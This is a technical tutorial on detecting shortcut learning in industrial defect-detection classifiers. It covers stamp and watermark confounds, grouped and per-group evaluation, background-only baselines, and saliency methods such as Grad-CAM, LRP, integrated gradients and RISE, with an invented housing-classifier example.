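# Finding shortcut learning in industrial defect detection with saliency maps

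## How an inspection model learns a mark instead of a defect

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for scratches, cracks, dents, pores and other defects. In many plants the software is now a neural network, which engineers train on example images instead of programming rule by rule. This training can go wrong through shortcut learning, in which the network classifies its example images correctly but relies on a pattern that happens to accompany the defective parts in those images, such as a watermark, a stamp or an ID tag. When the pattern disappears, or appears on sound parts too, the network makes mistakes. Engineers look for shortcut learning with saliency maps, which score each region of an image by its estimated contribution to the network's output. The scores form a heatmap over the image, and high scores on a stamp in the corner are a reason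 to investigate.

### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and their images

The simplest inspection model takes one image of a part and estimates the probability that the part is defective, as a number between 0 and 1. A threshold turns this estimate into a verdict, good or defective. A missed defect is a defective part that the model passes, and a false reject is a good part that it flags. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this image-level classification from object detection, which draws a box around the defect, and from segmentation, which outlines it pixel by pixel. An image-level verdict doesn't include a location, so "defective" looks the same whether it came from a crack or from a corner of the frame.

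A classifier learns from labelled images of both good and defective parts. The review *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) lists one that sorts ceramic pieces and reached 98% accuracy in a stoneware factory. An anomaly detector learns from good parts only and scores how far a new image departs from them. The same review lists one for aerospace welds that was developed without any defective samples. Plants often prefer anomaly detectors because, as *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) explains, manufacturing defects are infrequent and vary widely. Anomaly detectors can learn shortcuts too, but the classifier is the clearer case because a mark can correlate with the "defective" label it is trained on.

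To build a classifier, engineers collect labelled images and randomly split them into a larger training set and a smaller held-out set. The training program compares the model's output on each training image with the label, measures the difference as a number called the loss, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. It never adjusts the weights on the held-out images. The share of those images that the finished model classifies correctly is its held-out accuracy. Both sets come from the same cameras, weeks and export software.

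### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. Most later work builds on this definition. They arrive at it by narrowing down the possible rules. Many rules fail even on the training images. Some succeed on the training images but fail on held-out images, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut succeeds on both and fails only when the images change in some systematic way. The intended rule also works after that change because it uses the feature that people had in mind.

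In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, so it had learned location. Shape would also have worked on the training images, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training images don't show which of these rules is the right one. For a defect classifier, the intended feature is the damage to the part, and a mark is any pattern in the image that is not part of that damage.

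### The horse watermark

The best-documented mark in an image collection comes from outside industry, in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. Researchers used the set for years to compare image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) examined a Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network on it. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. For each model, they computed heatmaps by passing the output score backwards through the model and dividing it among the pixels.

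The network's heatmap for a picture of a horse covered the horse. The Fisher vector model's heatmap for the same picture was concentrated almost entirely in the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag. The same corner was also hot when the model's heatmaps were averaged over a sample of horse images.

Largely the same team followed this up in Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They found similar watermarks at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images, in both the training and test portions, and traced them to a single horse-themed online picture repository. When they erased the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the watermark onto an image of a sports car in a green meadow, the model classified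 it as a horse. Erasing the watermark barely changed the deep network's output. Yet the two models had almost the same average precision on the horse class (a measure of how well a model ranks images of the class above all others), with 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network.

Nobody noticed the tags for years. According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a program had gathered the images automatically from the photo site Flickr, and presumably no one had checked the thousands of pictures for tags. They call a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reason a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from the questioner's reactions.

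A tag on a fifth of the horse images cannot by itself explain a score of 80%. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found that the Fisher vector model identified horses in several ways: by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide ones, by the hurdles on show-jumping courses, and in some images by the horse and rider. This matters for auditing an inspection model, because a model can depend entirely on a mark in one batch of images and hardly at all in the next.

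The second detail is that the deep network seemed immune to the tag, a result that is easy to overinterpret. Lapuschkin and colleagues credit its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", which had already given it features for horse-like animals. That seems likely, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the network's final training also used the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector model used the 2007 edition. Other deep models did pick up the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports an experiment with VGG16, a standard deep network, trained on the 2007 images. On the horse picture shown, the tag kept high relevance even in a deliberately conservative version of the heatmap. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the same weakness in a one-class model.

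### How factory images acquire a mark

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates misleading correlations by their source. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as in the survey's example of a set of bird pictures where a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird image but on no landbird image. Factory stamps and export watermarks are of this second kind.

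Shortcuts can be expected in defect detection because defective parts are scarce. Dong and colleagues describe long collection cycles before a plant has enough of them to train on. Production lines turn out thousands of good parts, so a team is likely to collect its good images in one session from the production camera, and its defective ones over months from wherever people kept them. Any difference between those sources then correlates with the label.

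There is little evidence that this happens in practice. The clearest factory case involves sensor signals rather than images. In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded data from a high-speed press used in sheet-metal working, at stroke rates such as 80 and 225 per minute, to detect faulty production. Parts of the signal varied with the stroke rate, which was confounded with the fault label, so models trained on the recordings made incorrect predictions. For images, Dong and colleagues warn that a defect classifier may rely on background texture, lighting or artifacts of data acquisition, and may then perform worse on new production batches or imaging devices. They use this to motivate their method but do not test it. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) makes a similar general point about changes in illumination, sensor noise and acquisition conditions.

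Against that background, here are the routes by which a mark could get into an inspection dataset, with what supports each:

- Staff photograph suspect parts again at a review station, under another lamp and on another background. No published factory example documents this, so it is only plausible, but medicine has a close parallel. Geirhos and colleagues recount a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A review station is like a hospital where nearly every patient is ill.
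- Defective images pass through other software, which adds a logo or case number, or rescales and pads the picture. This too is only plausible for factories. Elsewhere, image processing has certainly created marks. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their deep network, the one that ignored the horse tag, partly recognised aeroplanes by the uniform strips that appeared when the preparation script padded photographs to a square by copying border pixels. Padding with random noise instead lowered the "aeroplane" score sharply.
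- The defective images date from other days, or from another camera. The warning from Dong and colleagues covers this route, and the press data are its nearest documented relative, with a machine setting in place of a camera setting.
- Somebody labels the part before the camera sees it, with a sticker, a chalk ring or a tag. Some products carry a tag in any case, as insulators with ID tags do. That a label applied because of a defect has misled an inspection model is plausible and no more. A chalk ring would be especially awkward, since it sits right beside the damage and a heatmap centred on it would look correct.
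- Most of the defects come from one bad lot. The casting skin or surface tone of that lot, or the supplier's logo, could then stand in for the defect. This is again only plausible, and such a mark might have no sharp outline for an auditor to spot.

### An invented example: the housing classifier

The factory and numbers in this example are invented. A factory makes cast metal housings and wants a classifier that flags cracks and scratches. Its engineers collect 10,000 images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 9,000 of good housings and 1,000 of defective ones. Of the defective images, 900 went through a review station whose export program adds a watermark to the lower right corner. The watermark is 200 by 100 pixels, or 2% of the image area. The other 100 defective images came straight from the line camera and have no watermark. Another 90 images, all of good housings, also have the watermark, because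 inspectors sometimes send a suspect housing to review and then clear it. The engineers randomly select 8,000 images for training and hold out the other 2,000.

| | Stamped | Not stamped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Good | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

A simple rule could call a housing defective if the stamp is present and good if it is absent. This rule classifies 900 defective and 8,910 good images correctly, or 98.1% of the collection, without using any pixels that show metal.

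### Why training favours the stamp

The usual loss for a two-way classifier is the cross-entropy. For an image with label $y$ (1 for defective, 0 for good) and model output $p$, it is

$$\ell = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

The loss depends only on the label and the output $p$, not on which pixels produced $p$. For the same label, an output of 0.9 gives the same loss whether it is based on a crack or on the stamp.

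In the housing example, detecting the stamp alone removes roughly three quarters of the loss. A model that has learned only the overall defect rate outputs 0.1 for every image, and its average loss is about 0.33. A model that also detects the stamp can output 0.91 for stamped images (900 out of 990 are defective) and 0.011 for the rest (100 out of 9,010), which lowers its average loss to about 0.09.

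Once the model detects the stamp, it also learns less about anything else from the same images. Each image corrects the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, by an amount of size $|p-y|$. For a stamped defective housing, this starts at 0.9 and drops to about 0.09 once the model detects the stamp. The nine tenths of defective images that carry the stamp therefore contribute much less to learning about cracks. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that standard training favours simple functions to begin with.

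A model may rely on the stamp even though cracks are the better predictor. With good images, cracks ought to identify nearly every defective housing, while the stamp misses 100. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a model's reliance on a feature depends on both its predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one experiment, they generated images of a circle and a square, let each shape's colour carry information about the label, and varied the sizes. When both shapes were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the larger one. At an availability ratio of four to one, set by the shapes' pixel footprints, it over-relied on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. In companion experiments on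 synthetic non-image data, linear models were nearly free of this bias, a single non-linear layer was enough to introduce it, and extra depth made it worse.

By this measure the stamp has a large advantage. A scratch 300 pixels long and 2 wide covers 0.06% of a housing image, about one thirty-third of the stamp's area. The stamp also has the same shape, contrast and position every time, while scratches vary in all three and can resemble harmless machining lines. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models tend to favour the shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one. Coloured shapes differ greatly from cast metal, so these results indicate which feature a network will favour but not how strongly.

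That leaves the 100 defective housings without a stamp, about 80 of them in the training portion. They still produce large corrections, which could in principle make the network learn what a crack looks like, though from 80 examples instead of 800. But according to the survey, networks with far more weights than they need may instead memorise the training images that lack the shortcut. The training loss then falls almost to zero, even though the model has no usable rule for recognising a crack on a new housing.

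## Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the shortcut

Held-out images expose ordinary overfitting but usually not a shortcut, because engineers pick them at random. A random split puts every kind of image on both sides in roughly the same proportion. In the invented housing collection, the 2,000 held-out images would contain about one fifth of each original count: 180 stamped defective housings, 20 unstamped defective ones, 18 stamped good ones and 1,782 unstamped good ones. The rule "defective if stamped" therefore scores about 98.1% on both the held-out and the training images. A bigger held-out set would only make that figure more precise. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every image is held out once, would produce about the same figure each time.

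*A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023) warns that the held-out score from a random split may be a poor guide to performance in production. Using a random split assumes that production will bring nothing new, but real images drift and unfamiliar defects appear.

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one, using data with a planted correlation. In both the training and the validation data, the tumour slices all came from scanners of one magnetic field strength and the tumour-free slices all came from scanners of another. Scans from the two kinds of scanner look alike to a person. The networks scored 99% on the validation images, but only 52% and 55% on images from 150 other patients, picked at random without the planted link. Networks trained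 on ordinary random samples of patients had reached only 71% to 79% in validation, so validation accuracy made the networks trained on the planted link look better. Planting a link between tumours and the patients' ethnicity in the same way did much less harm, with test accuracy still above 70%, so a correlation in the data doesn't always lead to heavy reliance on it.

### The housing example in numbers

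A real inspection model would probably learn something about cracks as well as the stamp. Suppose the housing classifier responds to two cues and flags a housing if either one fires. The defect cue, which is whatever the model has learned about damaged metal, fires on 70% of defective housings and 2% of good ones. The stamp cue fires whenever the stamp is present, which is on 90% of defective housings and 1% of good ones. Suppose also that the two cues fire independently within each class.

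The model misses a defective housing only when both cues stay silent. Its recall, the share of defective housings that it flags, is therefore

$$1-(1-0.70)(1-0.90)=1-0.3\times0.1=97\%.$$

It passes a good housing only when both cues stay silent too, so its false-reject rate is

$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.01)=1-0.98\times0.99\approx3\%.$$

These held-out results look like those of a good inspection model. If the export program stops adding the stamp, the model has only the defect cue left to use. If someone installs the program on the line camera, every image gets a stamp and the model rejects every housing.

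| Condition | Missed defects per 100 defective parts | False rejects per 100 good parts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 3 | 3 |
| No part has the stamp | 30 | 2 |
| Every part has the stamp | 0 | 100 |

Plant staff would notice the last case within minutes. They might not notice the middle one, where missed defects rise tenfold while false rejects fall slightly. Overall accuracy could even rise. The model's held-out accuracy is 97.0% on the collection, which is 10% defective. On a production line with 1% defective parts and no stamps, its accuracy would be 97.7%, because nearly all the parts are good and it does slightly better on those. To discover the change, someone would have to re-inspect parts the model had passed or wait for customer complaints.

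The independence assumption probably overstates how well the held-out test can reveal the shortcut. Inspectors may well send the least obvious defects to the review station, in which case the stamp would appear on exactly the housings where the defect cue fails. In the extreme case, held-out recall would be 100% but would still fall to 70% without the stamp.

### A measured case from chest X-rays

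The clearest measurement of this kind on real, unplanted marks comes from medicine. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), the published version of *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues imitated the early pandemic, when hospitals had few scans of COVID-19 patients. They combined 342 positive and 193 negative scans from a GitHub collection, gathered from many places, with 2,597 negative scans from an older archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative scans, using image features from a network that others had trained on radiology images.

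On the test set, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% and a false positive rate of 14%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and on negatives, so the more common class doesn't dominate. The classifier was right about all 45 negative scans from the NIH, but on the GitHub scans alone, its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%.

Every positive scan came from GitHub, but only 6% of the negative scans in the training set did. A rule that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub scan positive would have been right about all 70 positives in the test set and wrong about 25 of the 70 negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. A classifier could therefore have achieved most of the headline score from the source alone. The researchers had also put a larger share of GitHub negatives in the test set than in the training set. If the test set had matched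 the training set, with only 6% of its negatives from GitHub, the same error rates on each source would have lowered the classifier's false positive rate to about 2.5% and raised its balanced accuracy to about 94%.

The 40% figure comes from 25 scans, about 10 of which were misclassified, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The GitHub scans are also more varied and may be harder to classify. But heatmaps in the same work showed the classifier relying on text annotations in the scans, which makes a shortcut the more likely explanation. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* notes that anyone who didn't know the scans' sources, or didn't look at them separately, could easily have missed the problem.

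### Splitting by lot, station, camera or date

An auditor can look for a shortcut without a heatmap, usually starting with a grouped split. This split puts all images from the same production lot, station, camera or date in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested on groups that were absent from training. If it scores much worse than under a random split, it was relying on something specific to the training groups.

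For *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) photographed 172 waste objects many times each. A random split put photographs of 155 of these objects in both the training and test sets. For networks trained from scratch, the split overstated accuracy on unseen objects by 15 to 19 percentage points. Of the 30 earlier waste studies they reviewed, 20 had split their data image by image and 9 didn't describe their split.

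Grouping by object still didn't reveal how much accuracy would fall on data from another city. Jahan and colleagues' best network with pretraining on a large general image collection reached an F1 score (which combines missed items and false alarms) of 98.8% on unseen objects. When they tested pretrained networks on a dataset from another city, accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points. The held-out objects were new, but their photographs came from the same phones, rooms and daylight as the training photographs. The drop doesn't prove that the networks relied on a shortcut, since the other city's waste also differs.

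The right way to group images for the split therefore depends on where the mark comes from. In the housing example, a split by lot would not help, because suspect housings from every lot go to the same review station, so the stamp also appears with the defects in the held-out lots. A split by date would work only if the station began or stopped stamping partway through the collection. A split by station breaks the link between stamp and defect, because a model trained only on the line camera's images never sees a stamp and cannot learn to use it. But that model has 100 defective housings to learn from instead of about 800, and its score is for a newly trained model, which may behave differently from the one on the production line.

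A grouped split also doesn't necessarily lower the score. Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues (2026), in *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images*, inspected 799 nuts in 101 scans of up to eight nuts each. Averaged over 17 methods, balanced accuracy was 82.8% when they kept all the nuts from a scan on the same side of the split and 81.5% when they split nut by nut. This suggests that the models gained nothing from recognising a scan. No split of these images can test whether models use marks left by a particular lot or scanner, because all the nuts came from one commercial lot and one scanner. Their best method scored from 83.8% to 88.9% over five random versions of the grouped split, so with a dataset of this size a gap of two or three points on one split is probably noise.

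Duplicates can undermine a grouped split without anyone noticing. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) split semiconductor wafer maps by manufacturing lot, since wafers from one lot tend to have similar defects. The maps came from WM-811K, a public collection of 811,457 diagrams showing which chips on a wafer failed. The collection also has a ready-made split in which no lot appears on both sides, but *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) found identical maps on both sides of it.

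Duplicate images are hard to remove from inspection datasets. Bai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) explain in *VISION Datasets* that two sound parts in the same fixture can look like copies of one image, while a small defect barely changes the picture. When they prepared 14 industrial datasets, they deleted only files that were identical byte for byte. They compared defect regions to keep images with similar defects on the same side of the train-test split, and where file names contained a serial number, they also kept all images of one unit together. File names are often the only production record an auditor gets, so they are also worth checking for station codes and dates.

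### Results per group

An auditor can keep the same split and model and count the errors separately for each group, as in the X-ray case. This takes less work than a grouped split because it requires no retraining, and it evaluates the model that the plant uses.

For the housing classifier, the revealing groups are stamped and unstamped images:

| Held-out images | Missed defects | False rejects |
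|---|---|---|
| Stamped | 0 of 180 | 18 of 18 |
| Not stamped | 6 of 20 | about 36 of 1,782 |

A model that rejects every stamped good housing is almost certainly responding to the stamp or to something that comes with it. The missed defects are weaker evidence, because six misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 12% to 54%. The cells that matter most are usually the smallest, because they hold the exceptions to the correlation. It is worth collecting more images for those cells before debating the percentages.

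Breaking accuracy down by group reveals the shortcut only if somebody has recorded the right group. Suppose the auditor has lot numbers but no record of the stamp, and every lot has stamps in the same proportions. Recall is then about 97% and false rejects about 3% in every lot. These even results look reassuring, but they would be the same whether or not the model used the stamp. If the correlation between mark and label were perfect, as in the MRI experiment by Won and colleagues, even a record of the mark wouldn't help, because the held-out data would contain no exceptions to the correlation.

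A gap in accuracy between groups may not come from a shortcut. One station may handle more difficult defects or have a dirty lens, and even a model that relies only on damage would do worse there.

### A classifier that sees only the background

The remaining check is whether the label can be predicted from parts of the image that should be irrelevant. An engineer crops or masks the product out of every image, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. If the background is unrelated to the defect, the classifier should do no better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend baselines of this type, which perform surprisingly well without the intended feature.

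*Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) examines a set of 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes, taken with one camera against a plain grey or black background. Published models had classified them with accuracies above 98%. Noyan kept only eight pixels from each image, at the four corners and the middle of each side, and trained a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) on them. It reached 49.0% accuracy on held-out images, against 2.6% for random guessing among 38 equally common classes. As a control, he repeated the test on handwritten digits with a uniform background and got 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

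A plain background does not prevent shortcut learning, and a controlled setup may make the problem worse. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Model and Shamir extracted a small, blank-looking area from each image in several object-recognition datasets. Classifiers trained on those areas beat chance on every dataset. According to *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), the effect is substantially stronger for objects photographed in controlled environments, and an inspection station is such an environment.

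Performance on the housings should be measured by balanced accuracy, because a classifier that labels every housing "good" is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. A background classifier that relied on the stamp would have a balanced accuracy of about 94.5%, and nobody would need to know beforehand that the stamp existed.

The mask should have the same size and position in every image, whatever the label. *Noise or Signal* (2020) criticises an earlier background-only dataset because the large black rectangles over the objects introduced biases of their own. Blacking out only the defects in inspection images would be worse, because the black patch would identify every defective image.

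A high score with the part masked shows only that the images contain a shortcut. The production model may not use it, just as the deep network of Lapuschkin and colleagues made little use of the horse tag. A low score does not rule out a shortcut, because the mark may be on the part itself, like a chalk ring or an ID tag, and the mask would hide it. Similarly, deleting the backgrounds does not remove differences in how people took the pictures, because those differences also affect the object itself. Noyan predicted the class from a single measure of each image's blur, with 11.7% accuracy for whole images and still 10.0% for leaves with the background removed, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

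When a mark on the part is unrecorded, an auditor who knows which station each image came from can adapt another suggestion from Geirhos and colleagues, which is to train a classifier to tell two datasets apart. Here the classifier would try to identify the station from images of good parts only. If it succeeds, the images contain some signature of the station, which the auditor can then look for. But if every station puts the same ring around every defect and never around a good part, no split of the existing images will contain an exception. Someone then has to check which regions the model responds to, and photograph new parts or edit images so that the ring and the defect no longer always appear together.

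## Choosing and computing the saliency overlay

Some saliency methods estimate a region's contribution from gradients or other internal quantities, while others hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. Two methods can give very different heatmaps for the same model and image, so an auditor needs to know how each one works. Grad-CAM is the usual starting point because it takes little computation and works on most convolutional networks.

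### Grad-CAM step by step

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which outputs a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that are high wherever the image contains a certain pattern, such as an edge or, in later layers, a line of print. The grids get coarser from layer to layer but keep their orientation, so the lower right cell still describes the lower right of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, whose patterns are the most specific to a class while still having a location. The method has five steps:

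1. Run the image through the network and take the score $y^c$ for class $c$, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
2. For every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, which is how fast the score rises when the value in that cell rises slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, to get one weight per map:

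$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up, and set negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

5. Enlarge this small grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, and colour it.

Suppose the last layer of the invented housing classifier had only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to sharp lines, including print, and the second to smooth metal. For one stamped housing, the maps and the gradients of the "defective" score are

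$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\-0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradients average 0.5 for the first map and −0.2 for the second, so sharp lines count towards "defective" and smooth metal counts against it. The weighted sum is

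$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&0.5\\-0.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&1.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower right cell, where the stamp is, holds 76% of the total saliency.

The averaging in step 3 discards how the gradient varies across the image. In the example, the score is four times as sensitive to sharp lines in the lower right as in the upper left (0.8 against 0.2). Multiplying each value by its own gradient would have put 88% of the saliency in the stamp's cell. Grad-CAM can therefore understate a mark that matters only in one fixed position. This problem doesn't arise at the final feature maps of networks such as ResNet, which average each map and pass the averages to a single linear layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a map. In that case, the cells of the saliency map also add up to the class score, apart from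 a constant, before the negative values are set to zero.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on its test images. The heatmaps were concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the researchers found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. However, most factory marks are much smaller targets than a face.

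### How a coarse layer blurs a small mark

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last grid typically has 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an input of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose the housing classifier shrinks its images to that size and ends in a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell then covers 143 by 143 pixels of the original image, which is about 2% of the image's area and as much as the entire stamp covers.

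If the stamp sits flush in the corner, it overlaps two cells of the bottom row. Even if only those cells are hot, the interpolated heat fades out towards the centres of the neighbouring cells, so the blob covers 7.7% of the image, nearly four times the area of the stamp. The blob would also cover a crack running past the stamp. A cell in the last layer usually draws on a larger part of the image than the square beneath it, so the pixels under the hottest spot may not be the ones that matter. Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar problem when they used 14 by 14 maps to outline objects and missed some bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin.

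An auditor can instead compute Grad-CAM on an earlier layer, such as one with a 56 by 56 grid, where each cell covers only 18 by 18 original pixels. But heatmaps from early layers are noisier and less specific to the class, because those layers respond to edges and textures of every kind. Domeniconi and colleagues propose RefineCAM, which enlarges the heatmaps of an early layer and the chosen deeper layers and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays hot only if it is hot in every layer. RefineCAM therefore cannot restore a mark that a deeper layer's heatmap leaves out. In their tests with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, RefineCAM raised a composite quality score from 0.37 to 0.51 on the network ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. The gain may overstate the improvement, because the score is partly based on how small the heatmap is, and multiplication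 tends to produce small heatmaps.

### Alternatives to Grad-CAM

The heatmaps that exposed the horse tag came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides each neuron's share of the output score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a share of 2 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. LRP works back layer by layer from the output to the pixels, and the whole process takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass.

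LRP needs a suitable rule for each type of layer, and the heatmap depends on those rules. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of two small networks that always have the same output but get different LRP values. An engineer who merges two layers to make a model run faster could therefore change its heatmaps without changing any of its predictions.

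Their own method, integrated gradients, addresses a weakness of plain gradients. Take the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, although the input clearly made a difference. Similarly, a model that is already certain about a stamped housing may barely respond to a slight change in the stamp. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image $x$. With $F$ as the model's output, the value for pixel $i$ is

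$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

The overlay's pixel values add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so an auditor can check the calculation by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference.

With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x_i')$ is zero for every black pixel. A black stamp therefore gets no saliency, however much the model relies on it. On a black-and-white label, all the saliency falls on the white parts. Rerunning the method with a white or noisy baseline is a simple way to catch this.

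Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how much the score drops at each position. It needs only the model's output, so it also works on a vendor's closed model if that model reports a score. A 64×64-pixel patch moved in steps of 8 pixels over a 224×224-pixel image takes 441 model runs. A small patch gives a sharper map but may hide too little of an object to change the score. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise.

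Occlusion can miss a mark if the model can reach the same classification from a second cue, as the two-cue housing classifier can. When a housing has both a stamp and a crack that the model detects, hiding either one leaves the other visible, so the score doesn't drop.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide about half of the image at once, in thousands of random patterns. For image $I$, masks $M_1,\dots,M_N$ and model output $f$, the saliency of pixel $\lambda$ is

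$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda),$$

which is the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Here $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. The masks start as random grids of 7 by 7 cells, which the program enlarges with soft edges and shifts by a random amount.

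RISE works on the housing with both a stamp and a crack, where occlusion fails. In a simplified case, the model outputs 1 if either feature is visible and 0 otherwise, and each mask has an independent 50% chance of hiding each feature. The average output is then 1 for masks that show the stamp, 1 for masks that show the crack, and 0.75 for masks that show an unrelated spot, so both features stand out from the background. However, RISE needs many runs of the model. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and still found noise in some maps.

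Vision transformers have their own saliency method, attention rollout. These networks cut the image into patches, and in each layer, attention weights determine how much each patch draws on the others. An extra classification token collects information from the patches, which the network uses to classify the image. Attention rollout averages the weights within each layer, mixes them equally with the identity matrix to account for information that skips the attention step, and multiplies the results across layers. The product estimates how much each patch contributes to the classification token, but it is the same for every class.

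| Method | Access needed | Cost per image | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One layer's feature maps and gradients | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | One grid cell |
| LRP | Every layer | About one forward and one backward pass | One pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the input | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | One pixel |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | One forward pass | One patch |
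| Occlusion | Output only | Hundreds of forward passes | About the size of the patch |
| RISE | Output only | Thousands of forward passes | About one mask cell |

### Settings that change the picture

An auditor has to choose which class to explain, as well as the method and layer. Software often computes the heatmap for the predicted class by default, so a housing that passes gets a heatmap for "good". To find a mark that the model associates with defects, the auditor should compute the "defective" heatmap for every image, including those that passed. If the model has separate outputs for "good" and "defective", its prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. That difference can serve as $y^c$, because Grad-CAM works with any differentiable output.

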